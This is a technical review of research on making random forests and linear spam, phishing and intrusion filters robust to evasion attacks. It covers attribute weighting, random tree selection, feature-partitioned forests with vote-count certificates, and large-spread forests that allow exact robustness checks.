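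Ding and colleagues also attacked the combined model itself in four ways. A direct gradient attack never succeeded, and ZOO, which estimates a gradient from small changes to the input, succeeded 5.4% of the time on AlexNet, compared with 89.7% against the plain network. Both attacks rely on a gradient that the forest doesn't have, so their failure doesn't show that the forest is robust. The other two attacks don't need the forest's gradient. One trained a substitute model on the combined model's outputs. The other, a boundary attack, started from an image of the target class and moved it closer to the original while the model still assigned it to that class. The table shows the substitute attack at the largest budget for each network. MNISTnet is a small network for handwritten digits.

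| Network | Substitute attack, plain network | Substitute attack, with forest | Boundary distance, plain network | Boundary distance, with forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 47.2% | 44.9% | 4.58 | 5.87 |
| VGG-16 | 70.3% | 69.7% | 5.66 | 5.74 |
| MNISTnet | 45.7% | 43.1% | 16.6 | 11.1 |

The substitute attack worked almost as well with the forest as without it. With the forest, the boundary attack needed a somewhat larger change for AlexNet, about the same for VGG-16 and a smaller one for MNISTnet. The attack ran for at most 100 steps, so smaller successful changes probably exist. The researchers did not repeat any of the four attacks with different numbers of trees, so the experiment provides no evidence that a larger forest resists an attack on the forest itself.

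### Trees that differ from the attacked tree

If forests are vulnerable because their trees fail on the same inputs, adding trees that make different decisions should help more than adding similar ones. Hsu and colleagues tested part of this idea on six data sets, including ones on credit risk, diabetes and repeat offending. For each data set, they generated roughly 100,000 to 1.5 million small decision trees, all nearly as accurate as the best tree. They attacked the best tree using the method by Kantchelian and colleagues, then measured the other trees' accuracy on the same altered inputs.

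The difference between two trees is the share of unaltered inputs they classify differently. Trees that differed more from the attacked tree were generally better at resisting adversarial examples made to fool it. The Spearman correlation between difference and resistance, which compares two rankings and runs from −1 to 1, was positive on all six data sets and above 0.7 on four. It was lower on the Adult income data and the bank marketing data, possibly because the trees there were more alike. On those two data sets, some trees that agreed with the attacked tree on every unaltered input still did well on the altered ones.

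Differences between trees matter because, on any set of altered inputs, the error rates of two trees can't differ by more than the share of those inputs on which the trees disagree. If the attack makes the first tree wrong on 90% of the inputs, and a second tree disagrees with it on only 10%, the second tree is wrong on at least 80%. Disagreement makes a lower error rate possible but doesn't guarantee it, because the second tree may be wrong on other inputs.

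This experiment measures how well attacks on one tree transfer to another. It supports a defence in which the operator replaces a tree after discovering an attack on it. A forest faces a different threat because its attacker can target the combined vote from the start. The trees in the experiment are also small and nearly optimal on their own, whereas those in a random forest may be individually weak.

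Hsu and colleagues attacked up to ten trees at once, choosing trees that differed as much as possible. As they added trees, the best, average and worst tree each became more accurate under attack, probably because fewer changes worked on every tree. But their attacker had to fool all ten trees, while an attacker facing a majority vote of ten trees needs to fool only five or six, depending on how the forest breaks ties. So the result doesn't show how much a forest would gain from the same diversity.

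### Longer computing time and larger evasion distance

An exact attack can take much longer on a large forest. Gerlach and colleagues found that the time to check a forest grew exponentially, or as a high-degree polynomial, with both the number and the depth of the trees. According to *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning*, the mixed-integer program grows only in proportion to the size of the forest, but can take too long to solve when there are many trees.

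The minimal evasion distance depends on the forest and the input, while the computing time also depends on the search method, so the extra time does not mean that the attacker needs a larger change. The verification method by Chen and colleagues ran hundreds of times faster than the mixed-integer approach on models trained on ten data sets, though it gives a lower bound on the distance instead of the exact value.

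Adding a forest can slow an attack without forcing it to make a larger change to the image. On MNISTnet, Ding and colleagues' boundary attack took 0.86 seconds against the plain network and 5,499.6 seconds against the version with a forest, about 6,400 times as long. Yet it found a smaller change against the forest. Ding and colleagues counted the longer time as a success for the defence. The delay may deter an attacker who must alter thousands of images, but not one who needs a single image and can wait an hour and a half.

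Slow computation also harms the defender. *Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles* (2020) reports that larger ensembles left a wider gap between the lower and upper bounds its search could establish. A wide gap leaves the defender less certain how robust the model is, whether or not the model is fragile.

Since the number of trees had so little effect on robustness, Gerlach and colleagues suggest estimating a suitable attack budget on a forest with far fewer trees of nearly the same depth. Using a tenth of the trees made the calculation between 10 and more than 1,000 times faster. The smaller forest is useful for comparing settings, but a certificate for it does not apply to the larger one. A defender who needs a proof has to check the forest that will be in use. Because this takes longer with more trees, there is a reason to stop adding them once accuracy and robustness have levelled off.

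## Spreading the forest's reliance over more attributes

Adding trees does little for robustness when most of them depend on the same attributes. In *Using Randomness to Improve Robustness of Machine-Learning Models Against Evasion Attacks*, Yang and Chen (2018) measured this dependence using Spambase, a set of 4,601 emails with 57 attributes, most of them frequencies of words and symbols. In an ordinary forest of 100 trees, nine attributes each appeared in at least 80 trees, and 22 each appeared in at least half.

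Changing an attribute that appears in 80 trees can affect far more votes than changing one that appears in five, though not necessarily all 80, because a given email may never reach the tests that use the attribute. Yang and Chen therefore grow forests that use vulnerable attributes less, and let a different random selection of trees vote on each email.

### Why sampling attributes at each split is not enough

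With 57 attributes, a random forest usually tries seven at each split. A given attribute then has only a 12% chance of being tried at any one split, but a tree makes many splits. The first three levels of a full tree alone contain seven splits.

| Attributes tried per split | Chance that a given attribute is available for at least one of the top seven tests | Same chance for all tests in a tree with 50 tests |
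|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 59% |
| 3 | 32% | 93% |
| 7 | 60% | 99.9% |
| 57 | 100% | 100% |

A strong attribute is chosen at many of the splits where it is available, so with seven attributes per split it ends up in most trees. Trying fewer attributes per split keeps it away from the top of many trees, where a single test applies to a large share of all emails, but it may still appear lower down. Weaker splits also separate the classes more slowly, so the tree needs more of them. With one attribute per split, increasing the number of tests to 100 raises the chance in the last column from 59% to 83%.

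When the algorithm tries only one attribute per split, useless attributes appear about as often as informative ones, and the individual trees become less accurate. Yang and Chen did not report how this setting affects evasion, so it is unclear how many more changes a spammer would need.

Attacks on ordinary forests also concentrate on a few attributes. Allagan, Elbakary and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness, Cost, and Attack-Surface Concentration in Phishing Detection*, trained a forest of 100 trees to detect phishing websites from 30 attributes. They searched for the cheapest edits that would get each of 300 detected sites past the forest. Three attributes accounted for 84% of the edits, and the first edit changed the same attribute in 58% of cases.

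### Even weights in linear spam filters

The idea of spreading a model's reliance was first tested on linear classifiers, which add up a weight for each attribute of an email. Globerson and Roweis warned in 2006 against giving too much weight to any single attribute. Suppose two filters block an email when its score exceeds 3, and a spam email contains four suspicious words:

| Filter | Weights of the four words | Score | Words the spammer must remove |
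|---|---|---|---|
| Uneven | 5, 1, 1, 1 | 8 | 1 |
| Even | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 8 | 3 |

Evenly spread weights help here because the spammer's effort depends on the number of changes. If the spammer could instead reduce all four attributes gradually from 1 towards 0, both filters would let the email through once each attribute had fallen by 0.625. *Secure Kernel Machines Against Evasion Attacks* likewise reports that the best constraint on a linear classifier's weights depends on the kind of attack.

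Kolcz and Teo (2009), in *Feature weighting for improved classifier robustness*, proposed training several linear classifiers on random subsets of the attributes and averaging their weights. A classifier whose subset lacks the strongest words has to give more weight to the others.

Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2010), in *Multiple classifier systems for robust classifier design in adversarial environments*, recognized this as the random subspace method and tested it on spam filters. They measured the evenness of the weights on a scale from 0, when one attribute has all the weight, to 1, when all weights are equal. One of the filters was SpamAssassin, which combines hundreds of yes-or-no tests, nine of them much stronger than the rest. When a support vector machine set the weights, the results were:

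| Method | Evenness of the weights |
|---|---|
| One classifier with all attributes | 0.147 |
| 20 classifiers, each with 80% of the attributes | 0.207 |
| 20 classifiers, each with 50% of the attributes | 0.365 |
| 20 classifiers, each with 30% of the attributes | 0.434 |

Random subspaces almost always made SpamAssassin harder to evade, even for an attacker who knew every weight, although they often made it slightly less accurate on unaltered email. The results differed for text classifiers that used 20,000 words and already had more even weights. Smaller subsets did not consistently even out those weights further. Random subspaces never made the support vector machine harder to evade for an attacker who knew every weight, but they did help against one who didn't know which words mattered most.

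The method therefore seems most useful when a few attributes dominate, as in the Spambase forest. However, Biggio and colleagues tested only linear classifiers, not forests.

### Growing the forest twice

Yang and Chen keep the sampling at each split but make vulnerable attributes less likely to win. (The method also appears in Yang, Chen and Gangopadhyay (2019), in *Using Randomness to Improve Robustness of Tree-based Models Against Evasion Attacks*.) Their weighted forest takes five steps:

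1. Grow an ordinary random forest.
2. Calculate a differential ratio for every test in it, as an estimate of how much an attacker gains by crossing the threshold.
3. Take each attribute's highest ratio in each tree and average these values over all the trees. A tree that never tests the attribute counts as 0.
4. Turn the average into a weight, which is lower for more vulnerable attributes.
5. Grow a second forest. At each split, multiply every candidate attribute's score by its weight before choosing the best.

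The differential ratio of a test is

|p₁ − p₂| × n / N

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares of malicious training examples on the two sides of the test, n is the number of examples that reach it, and N is the size of the training set. The ratio is high when one side is mostly spam, the other is mostly legitimate and many emails reach the test.

In one of the published examples, 1,100 of 2,000 emails reach a test on dollar signs. One side is 90% spam and the other 10%, so the ratio is 0.8 × 0.55 = 0.44. A test on the string "000" also receives 1,100 emails, but its sides are 67% and 10% spam, which gives 0.31. (The paper prints 0.88 and 0.62, twice what its formula gives, but the order is the same.)

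Information gain, a common measure for choosing splits, ranks these two tests in the opposite order. It measures how much a split reduces the mixing of classes, which depends on how many emails go to each side. The published gains are 0.19 for dollar signs and 0.26 for "000". Those values fit a dollar-sign test that splits the emails 100 to 1,000 and a "000" test that splits them 500 to 600. The dollar-sign test gains less information because its split is so uneven, but a spammer who gets an email to the other side of it moves from a group that is 90% spam to one that is 10% spam.

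The differential ratio has its own weakness, because it does not depend on which side is larger. It is 0.44 whether the 90% side has 1,000 emails or 100, although 900 spam emails could benefit from crossing the threshold in the first case and only 90 in the second.

The weight of an attribute is

w = e^(−r × d / c)

where d is its average differential ratio, c is the cost of changing it, and r controls the strength of the penalty. With r = 0, every weight is 1 and the second forest is an ordinary one. Yang and Chen give the example of two attributes with average ratios of 0.53 and 0.01. The table adds other values of r and a case in which the first attribute costs four times as much to change.

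| Average ratio | Cost | Weight at r = 1.5 | Weight at r = 4 | Weight at r = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.53 | 1 | 0.452 | 0.120 | 0.005 |
| 0.53 | 4 | 0.820 | 0.589 | 0.266 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.985 | 0.961 | 0.905 |

At r = 1.5 and equal cost, the published weights are 0.45 for the more vulnerable attribute and 0.98 for the less vulnerable one. The algorithm therefore chooses the more vulnerable attribute only if its best split scores at least about 2.2 times as high. If the two attributes' best splits score 0.20 and 0.12, the weighted scores are 0.09 and 0.12, and the algorithm chooses the less vulnerable attribute. If the more vulnerable attribute scores 0.30 instead, its weighted score is 0.14, and the algorithm chooses it. The forest can thus keep using a strong attribute where the alternatives are much worse. If the weight were simply inversely proportional to the ratio, without the exponential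 function, the more vulnerable attribute's split would have to score 53 times as high.

The penalty can be too strong. As Yang and Chen raised r, the average number of changes an attacker needed grew, levelled off and eventually started to fall. The best value of r was about 1.5 on Spambase and 4.0 on a network traffic dataset. With a very large r, the second forest avoids the originally vulnerable attributes so strictly that it relies too much on others, which become the new weak points. The algorithm doesn't detect this because it calculates the weights only once, from the first forest. A builder can check for new weak points by recalculating the ratios on the second forest.

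The effect of the weights also depends on how many attributes the algorithm tries at each split. If it tries only one, it has no choice to make, so the weights have no effect. A builder therefore cannot expect the full benefit of both weighting attributes and trying very few per split.

### Letting a random selection of trees vote

After growing the weighted forest, Yang and Chen use a standard clustering method to group similar trees. They measure the similarity of two trees by adding the differential ratios of the attributes the trees share. For each email, the filter draws a few trees at random from every group, and only those trees vote. The best setting Yang and Chen tried was ten groups on Spambase and five on the network data, with five trees drawn from each group.

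Drawing from every group reduces the chance that the voting trees all depend on the same attributes. Using fewer trees made evasion harder in most cases but reduced the share of spam detected, considerably on Spambase. Yang and Chen recommend starting with many groups and many trees from each, then lowering both numbers until detection starts to decline.

The random draw also keeps a spammer from being sure which trees will vote on an email. This uncertainty matters only when the vote is close. For simplicity, suppose that 50 of a forest's 100 trees are drawn at random for each email, ignoring the groups, and that a tie counts as spam. If 45 of the 100 trees classify an altered email as spam, the filter blocks it about 21% of the time. If only 30 do, the filter blocks it less than once in 10,000 times, so the spammer can overcome the randomness by making a few more changes.

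Repeated queries weaken it further. A spammer who submits each version of an email many times can estimate how often it gets through, then search for changes that raise that rate. An attacker who needs only one success can also keep resubmitting the same altered file, since one that passes 10% of the time has an 88% chance of passing at least once in 20 attempts. The filter could use a secret key to select the same trees whenever it receives the same input, but the attacker could then change an unimportant attribute to get a new selection.

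Biggio, Fumera and Roli had earlier proposed using random decisions to hide groups of classifiers, in *Adversarial Pattern Classification Using Multiple Classifiers and Randomisation* (2008). Two years later, Biggio and colleagues wrote that this study had used unrealistic assumptions and not led to clear conclusions.

In a more recent experiment, the choice of attributes mattered much more than the random selection of classifiers. Memarzadehsaghezi, Madani and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Ensemble of Selectively Strengthened and Augmented Predictors*, trained ten classifiers on different sets of attributes and selected about a third of the classifiers at random for each input. They favoured attributes that accuracy depended on heavily but that could undergo small random changes with little loss of accuracy.

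| Version | Attack success | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original support vector machine | 100% | 94.2% |
| Full method | 32.5% | 96.5% |
| Without random selection of classifiers | 35.6% | 96.5% |
| Without selection of attributes | 51.5% | 91.7% |

Random selection lowered the attacker's success rate by only three percentage points, but it made the search longer. The attacker needed more queries against the full method than against the original model for 78% of inputs, compared with 66% without random selection. The experiment used 600 artificial inputs with ten attributes and did not test a random forest, so these effects may be much larger or smaller on real spam.

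### A limit on how many votes a change can turn

Yang and Chen also derive a guarantee from the number of trees that use each attribute. They call a path from the root to a leaf critical if the leaf predicts "spam". An attribute's critical count is the number of trees in which it lies on a critical path. To flip a tree's vote from "spam" to "legitimate", the spammer must change an attribute on one of the tree's critical paths, so changing one attribute can flip no more votes than its critical count.

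Suppose M trees vote and a tie counts as spam. Let t be the largest total critical count of any k attributes. If an email has at least

⌈M/2⌉ + t

spam votes, where ⌈M/2⌉ is half the number of trees rounded up, then no change to k attributes can get it through.

Their example uses three small trees and a spam email that all three detect:

| Tree | Attributes on its critical paths |
|---|---|
| 1 | The word "remove", dollar signs |
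| 2 | Exclamation marks, the string "000" |
| 3 | Dollar signs, capital letters |

Dollar signs have a critical count of 2, and every other attribute has a count of 1. The guarantee against one change depends on which trees vote:

| Voting trees | Votes required for the guarantee | Guaranteed number of changes | Changes this email actually needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 | 4, but only 3 trees vote | None beyond 1 | 2 |
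| 1 and 2 | 2 | At least 2 | 3 |
| 1 and 3 | 3, but only 2 trees vote | None beyond 1 | 2 |

Clustering would put trees 1 and 3 in the same group because both use dollar signs. Drawing one tree from each group then always pairs tree 2 with tree 1 or tree 3. The guarantee can be exact, since for a similar email with fewer exclamation marks, the spammer can evade trees 1 and 2 by changing only dollar signs and "000".

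The improvement from two changes to three partly comes from a stricter voting rule. With three voters, the email gets through if two trees vote that it is legitimate, whereas with two voters, both must. If all three had to, the spammer would need four changes. Requiring a unanimous vote also blocks more legitimate email, because one mistaken tree is enough to block it. With 50 voters, the treatment of ties matters much less.

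For an ordinary Spambase forest, the guarantee is probably useless. When trees grow until each leaf contains one class, every test has a spam leaf below it, so an attribute's critical count is the number of trees that test it. If that count is 80 in a forest of 100 trees, an email would need 130 spam votes to be protected against a single change, but the forest has only 100 votes.

Clustering can lower the counts. Suppose five trees vote from each of ten groups. If no attribute appears in more than two groups, changing one attribute can affect at most ten of the 50 voters. An email with 35 spam votes then needs at least two changes to evade detection, and an email with 45 needs at least three. But if an attribute appears in all ten groups, changing it might affect all 50 voters, and the guarantee no longer holds. Strictly partitioning the attributes among the trees would prevent this overlap.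 Yang and Chen do not report how much the groups overlapped in their experiments or how many emails the guarantee covered.

A defender can get a stronger guarantee for a particular email by following its path through each tree. A tree's vote can change only if the spammer changes an attribute on that path. If dollar signs appear in 80 trees but on the email's path in only 15, a change to dollar signs can change at most 15 votes. The email then needs 65 spam votes instead of 130 to be protected against that change.

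### Experiments on spam and network traffic

Yang and Chen tested their forests on Spambase and on a sample of network traffic collected by Kyoto University in December 2015. The traffic sample has 45,390 records with 14 attributes, and about half are attacks. For Spambase, they trained on 70% of the emails and divided the rest between an attacker's practice set and the set under attack.

The attacker first looks for attributes that often change the model's answer:

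1. Submit a malicious email from the practice set.
2. If the model blocks it, choose an attribute at random, set it to its average value in legitimate email and submit the email again.
3. Repeat until the model accepts the email, and record the last attribute changed.
4. After practising on 50 emails, rank the attributes by how often they were the last one changed.

In the attack, the spammer changes the attributes of every email in this order, again setting them to their average values in legitimate emails. Practising on 200 emails instead of 50 made little difference. Yang and Chen repeated each experiment 20 times and averaged the results. The weighted forest in the table includes the random selection of trees.

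| Data and measure | Ordinary forest | Weighted forest with random selection |
|---|---|---|
| Spambase, attack success with up to 4 changes | 64% | 35% |
| Spambase, average changes needed | 4.1 | 8.9 |
| Network traffic, attack success with up to 3 changes | 95% | 55% |
| Network traffic, average changes needed | 2.8 | 4.0 |

The average number of changes more than doubled on Spambase but rose by only 43% on the network data. The network data has 14 attributes, so the trees have fewer alternatives and overlap more. Clustering did not clearly raise the average further on this data, and weights based on information gain worked about as well as those based on the differential ratio. On Spambase, the differential ratio worked better, and random selection added to the gain.

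Many emails could still evade the better Spambase forest with only a few changes. If the 35% success rate at four changes and the average of 8.9 changes come from the same attacker, the emails that resisted four changes needed at least 11.5 on average. The success rate is therefore more useful to a defender whose attackers can make four changes, because the average partly reflects emails that were already safe from them.

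The weighted forest detected nearly as much unaltered spam as the ordinary one. Yang and Chen also state that every model misclassified less than 10% of legitimate inputs, but they don't give the exact rates. It's therefore possible that the weighted forest is harder to evade partly because it labels more borderline email as spam, which would also block more legitimate mail. Comparing the forests at the same false alarm rate would show how much of the improvement comes from spreading reliance over more attributes.

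The attack's simplicity may also favor the weighted forest. The attack changes attributes in the same order for every email and uses one replacement value per attribute, although a smaller set of changes might work for a particular email. A fixed order works well when all emails share the same few weak points, but it can waste changes when the weak points differ, even if each email could still easily evade detection with changes chosen for it. Random tree selection can also distort the results of the practice phase, because an email may get through by luck after an unimportant change.

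Yang and Chen included a stronger attacker with "complete knowledge", but this attacker only practises on more emails, including those it will later attack, and never reads the forest's thresholds or leaves. The exact search by Kantchelian and colleagues could find the minimum number of changes needed to evade the weighted forest without random selection. With random selection, researchers would also have to specify how often an altered email must get through.

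### When some attributes are cheaper to change

In the experiments, every change had the same cost, but Allagan and colleagues based the cost of each change on how long a phisher would need to make it. Changing a page's links or certificate cost 1 or 2 units, while changing its traffic or the age of its domain cost 4 or 8. The attacker could only make attributes look less suspicious. The median cost of evading the ordinary forest was 2, so most phishers could evade it without changing traffic or domain age.

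The cost term in Yang and Chen's formula can account for this. In the weight table above, raising an attribute's cost from 1 to 4 raises its weight from 0.45 to 0.82 at r = 1.5. If the attacker cannot change an attribute at all, its cost is infinite and its weight is 1, however vulnerable it would otherwise be. If the formula gives every attribute the same cost, the weighted forest might use several easily changed attributes instead of a strong one that is hard to change. A spammer might then have to make more changes, but at a lower total cost.

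Removing most of the easily changed attributes may not be enough either. Allagan and colleagues trained another forest on eight attributes that were mostly hard to change but included the website's security certificate. Its accuracy fell from 95% to 90%, while the median evasion cost remained 2. In 97% of cases, the lowest-cost evasion began with the same attribute. For nearly all sites, this was the certificate, which a phisher can get for free within a day. When the researchers also ruled out making the hard-to-change attributes look fully legitimate, 18% of the sites could no longer evade the forest within the budget of 18 units, but the median for the others was still 2.

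All four ordinary models they tested on the full set of attributes had a median evasion cost of 2, and they conclude that attribute costs matter more than the choice of model. They prove only that if a certain share of sites can evade a model through one change at the lowest possible cost, at least that share has the lowest possible evasion cost. That share still depends on the model, and they did not test a weighted forest. Such a forest might require several low-cost changes where an ordinary one requires only one, but a phisher who can make all of them within a day would still evade it.

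## Dividing the attributes among the trees to obtain guarantees

Yang and Chen's guarantee fails when many trees share an attribute, and the weights in their forest only make such sharing less likely. A Feature Partitioned Forest strictly limits sharing by giving each tree its own set of attributes, so the builder knows in advance how many trees an attacker can affect. This design is suited to defending against an L0 attacker, who can change a few attributes by any amount. Large-spread forests address small changes to many attributes by keeping the thresholds of different trees apart, which makes an exact robustness check fast.

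### Growing a partitioned forest

*Feature Partitioning for Robust Tree Ensembles and their Certification in Adversarial Scenarios* introduced the partitioned forest in 2020. The builder first decides how many attributes, b, the attacker may change. The algorithm then works in rounds:

1. Divide the attributes at random into 2b + 1 sets of nearly equal size, with no attribute in two sets.
2. Grow one tree on each set, using only the attributes in that set.
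3. Keep these trees if their combined vote is more accurate than always answering with the most common class. Otherwise, draw a new division and try again.
4. Repeat for r rounds, with a new random division each time.

Within a round, each attribute belongs to only one tree. Changing b attributes can therefore affect at most b of the 2b + 1 trees, so at least b + 1 give the same answer as before. Over r rounds, the attacker can affect at most rb of the r(2b + 1) trees.

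With b = 2, each round has 5 sets, and 20 rounds produce 100 trees. An attacker who changes two attributes can affect at most two trees per round, or 40 in total. If 91 trees classify a spam email correctly, at least 51 still do so after the attack, and the email stays blocked. If only 90 do, the attack could produce a 50–50 tie. If the attacker changes only one attribute, 71 correct votes are enough.

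The paper calls a forest robust if most of its trees keep their answers under any attack within the budget. This does not guarantee a correct classification, because those trees may have been wrong before the attack. If only 60 of the 100 trees classify an email correctly, an attacker who changes the answers of 11 of them gets it misclassified, although the other 89 trees never change their answers. An input is certain to be safe against b changes only if fewer than r/2 trees are wrong before the attack. That limit is 10% of the trees for b = 2 and 4.5% for b = 5.

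The builder can relax this requirement by using more sets than the attacker's budget requires. The table shows the effect when the attacker makes two changes, and how many of Spambase's 57 attributes each tree would get.

| b used in training | Sets per round | Trees that two changes can reach | Trees that may be wrong beforehand | Attributes per tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 40% | Under 10% | 11 or 12 |
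| 3 | 7 | 29% | Under 21% | 8 or 9 |
| 4 | 9 | 22% | Under 28% | 6 or 7 |
| 5 | 11 | 18% | Under 32% | 5 or 6 |

More sets leave each tree with fewer attributes, so more trees are likely to be wrong.

The random subspace method, by contrast, draws each tree's attributes separately. If each of 100 trees gets 20% of the attributes, an attribute is available to 20 trees on average. With 57 attributes, one of them will typically end up in nearly 30 trees by chance, and an attacker can pick that one. A partition into five sets gives every attribute to exactly 20 trees.

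### Certifying individual inputs

The count of 91 votes is pessimistic because it ignores the email's path through each tree. The same paper therefore includes a certification method that follows these paths. It works on any voting forest and assumes, in the attacker's favour, that a tree that is already wrong stays wrong and that a tree becomes wrong as soon as the attacker can flip a test on the input's path.

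The method also accounts for the direction of each change. If an email passes the test "at most 2% dollar signs", only raising the share of dollar signs can flip the result. Each attribute therefore has two lists of trees, one for raising it and one for lowering it, and the attacker can use only one of them.

Suppose nine trees vote on a spam email and eight classify it correctly. The attacker can change two attributes and must flip four of those eight votes to change the majority.

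| Change | Correct trees it may turn |
|---|---|
| Lower the share of dollar signs | 1 and 2 |
| Raise the share of dollar signs | 3 |
| Remove links | 2 and 4 |
| Any other change to one attribute | At most one tree |

A fast version of the check adds the sizes of the two largest lists, gets four, and can't rule out an attack. An exhaustive version tries every combination and counts each tree once. Removing links and lowering the share of dollar signs affects only trees 1, 2 and 4, so the email is safe. Without separate lists for raising and lowering, dollar signs would seem to affect three trees, and even the exhaustive version couldn't certify the email.

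An attack may be impossible even if neither version certifies the input, because the leaf on the other side of a threshold may also predict "spam". A brute-force search can determine whether an attack exists by trying one value in each interval between thresholds. For three changes to the 30 attributes of the breast cancer data, a forest of 300 trees with eight leaves each can require about 1.5 billion trials per input.

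The journal version of the paper (2021) compares the bounds with the exact results for forests of about that size:

| b used in training | Attributes changed | True robust accuracy | Exhaustive bound | Fast bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 76.3% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 2 | 84.2% | 83.3% | 82.5% |
| 3 | 3 | 78.1% | 76.3% | 73.7% |
| 5 | 3 | 81.6% | 81.6% | 80.7% |

The bounds are close to the true values as long as the attacker stays within the budget used in training. In the first row, the attacker exceeds this budget and the method certifies nothing, although the forest still resists the attack on three quarters of the inputs.

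Running the two bounds first and using brute force only on the remaining inputs cut the average time per input from about an hour to 36 seconds for attacks with three changes. The full search was still needed for 18% of the inputs. The fast bound also works on images of handwritten digits, where brute force is infeasible. It showed that some partitioned forests keep a reasonable accuracy even when the attacker changes more than 20 of the 784 pixels.

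### Tests of partitioned forests

In the 2020 experiments, the partitioned and random subspace forests performed best with only eight leaves per tree. The random subspace method gave each tree 20% of the attributes, and the ordinary forest had no limit on leaves. The forests had about 100 trees for Spambase and breast cancer and 300 for Wine, a small set of chemical measurements with only 13 attributes. The results for Spambase were:

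| Forest | Rounds | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, 1 change | Robust accuracy, 2 changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | – | 96% | 58% | 18% |
| Random subspaces | – | 90% | 82% | 70% |
| Partitioned, b = 1 | 33 | 93% | 81% | 34% |
| Partitioned, b = 2 | 20 | 91% | 83% | 72% |
| Partitioned, b = 3 | 14 | 90% | 83% | 75% |
| Partitioned, b = 4 | 11 | 88% | 83% | 77% |
| Partitioned, b = 5 | 9 | 86% | 83% | 77% |

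Raising b from 1 to 2 gave the largest gain in robust accuracy against two changes. With b = 1, two changes can affect two of the three trees in each round. Values of b above 2 added a few points of robust accuracy but lowered clean accuracy by about as much.

This comparison favours the partitioned forest, because its trees had eight leaves and those in the ordinary forest were unrestricted. The journal version repeats the tests with up to 300 trees per forest and chooses the settings of each method for robust accuracy. (Its text still describes the ordinary forest as having no limit on leaves, but its tables list four or eight leaves per tree.)

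| Data and number of changes | Partitioned | Random subspaces | Ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spambase, 1 | 83.7% | 83.7% | 76.6% |
| Spambase, 2 | 78.2% | 73.6% | 44.9% |
| Breast cancer, 2 | 85.1% | 83.3% | 84.2% |
| Breast cancer, 3 | 81.6% | 65.8% | 61.4% |
| Wine, 2 | 75.0% | 72.2% | 38.9% |
| Wine, 3 | 61.1% | 44.4% | 0% |

The ordinary Spambase forest had a robust accuracy of 44.9% against two changes, compared with 18% in the earlier experiment. The limit on leaves is a likely reason, since small trees test fewer attributes. The number of trees and the test data also changed, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the limit, but a builder can try the limit without dividing the attributes.

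The partitioned forest's advantage is clearest against the strongest attacks. Some smaller differences mean little, because the breast cancer test set has only about 114 cases and the gap between 85.1% and 84.2% is a single case. In every test, the best partitioned forest had a b larger than the number of attributes the attacker changed, which fits the calculation above.

Dividing the attributes works poorly when few of them are informative. On Wine, seven attributes accounted for 90% of the importance in an ordinary forest. With b = 5 there are 11 sets, so at least four trees in every round get none of those seven. Clean accuracy was 88.9% with b = 5 and 97.2% with b = 2. Robust accuracy against three changes was 61.1%, lower than the roughly 74% that a model would get by always predicting the most common class.

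Adding rounds helped most when b was small. In the 2020 tests on breast cancer data, robust accuracy against two changes with b = 1 was 10.8% after one round, 67.0% after 15 and 69.1% after 30. With b = 5, it was 87.6% after one round of 11 trees and 89.7% after 30 rounds.

The journal version also tests a second way of counting votes, in which the trees in each round vote first and then the rounds vote. If 91 of the 100 trees in the example classify an email correctly, all five trees are right in at least 11 of the 20 rounds. Each of these rounds still votes correctly after any two changes, so the email is safe under this rule too. The rule also protects some emails that more trees misclassify, if those trees are concentrated in a few rounds. In the experiments, however, the two rules gave almost the same results.

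If an attacker can shift every attribute slightly, they can change the input to every tree, so the partition offers no guarantee. The guarantee can also fail when one edit changes several attributes. For example, padding an email with harmless text lowers many word frequencies at once, so a guarantee that allows for only two changed attributes doesn't cover it.

### Keeping thresholds apart

Gerlach and colleagues point out that how a defence builds trees can make exact checks faster or slower. Finding the smallest successful change is NP-complete for ordinary forests because attacks on different trees can conflict. In *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles*, Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues (2023) design forests in which these conflicts can't occur.

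Their example has three trees whose thresholds on one attribute are 10, 12 and 17. The attacker may change the attribute by up to k = 2. All three trees classify an input with the value 11 correctly.

| Tree | Threshold | Change that crosses it from 11 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | Lower the value by 1 |
| 2 | 12 | Raise the value by a little more than 1 |
| 3 | 17 | Out of reach |

Suppose a tree becomes wrong when the attacker moves the value across its threshold. The attacker can do this to tree 1 or tree 2 but not both, because they need opposite changes, so the forest is safe. The attacker never has this choice between trees 2 and 3, because their thresholds are 5 apart, so no value is within 2 of both.

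A forest is large-spread if, for every attribute f and every pair of thresholds v and v′ on f in two different trees,

|v − v′| > 2k

where k is the attack budget in L1, L2 or L-infinity distance. Thresholds in the same tree may be as close as the training algorithm likes. If an attacker could use the same attribute against two trees, the original value would lie within k of a threshold in each, and the two thresholds would be at most 2k apart. In a large-spread forest, each attribute of a given input can therefore help the attacker against only one tree. Attacks on different trees use different attributes, so the attacker can combine them freely.

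### An exact check in polynomial time

The check for a large-spread forest with an odd number of trees, m, has three steps:

1. For each tree, find the smallest change within the budget that makes it wrong. A tree that is already wrong needs a change of 0.
2. If fewer than (m + 1)/2 trees can be made wrong, the input is safe.
3. Otherwise, combine the (m + 1)/2 smallest changes. The attack works only if the combined change is within the budget.

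Suppose a forest has three trees and the attacker's budget is 0.9. The attacker can turn tree 1 by raising attribute A by 0.6 and tree 2 by lowering attribute B by 0.8, but can't turn tree 3 within the budget. Turning trees 1 and 2 together requires a change of 1.4 in L1 distance, 1.0 in L2 distance and 0.8 in L-infinity distance. The forest is safe under L1 and L2 but not under L-infinity.

The running time grows in proportion to N + m log m, where N is the number of nodes in the forest. The first term comes from walking through the trees once, and the second from sorting the changes by size.

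The large-spread condition makes this check of the forest's robustness exact but does not itself make any input safe. It can even remove protection like that in the earlier example, where trees 1 and 2 protected the input by requiring opposite changes. Under L-infinity distance, the attacker can change every attribute by k and attack all the trees at once.

### Moving the thresholds of a trained forest

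Calzavara and colleagues first considered selecting suitable trees from an ordinary forest. They proved that finding a large-spread subset of a given size is NP-hard, and in practice any two trees in their forests already broke the condition, because they used the same important attributes with the same or similar thresholds. Their algorithm therefore also moves thresholds:

1. Train an ordinary forest with two to six times as many trees as needed, and pick one tree at random.
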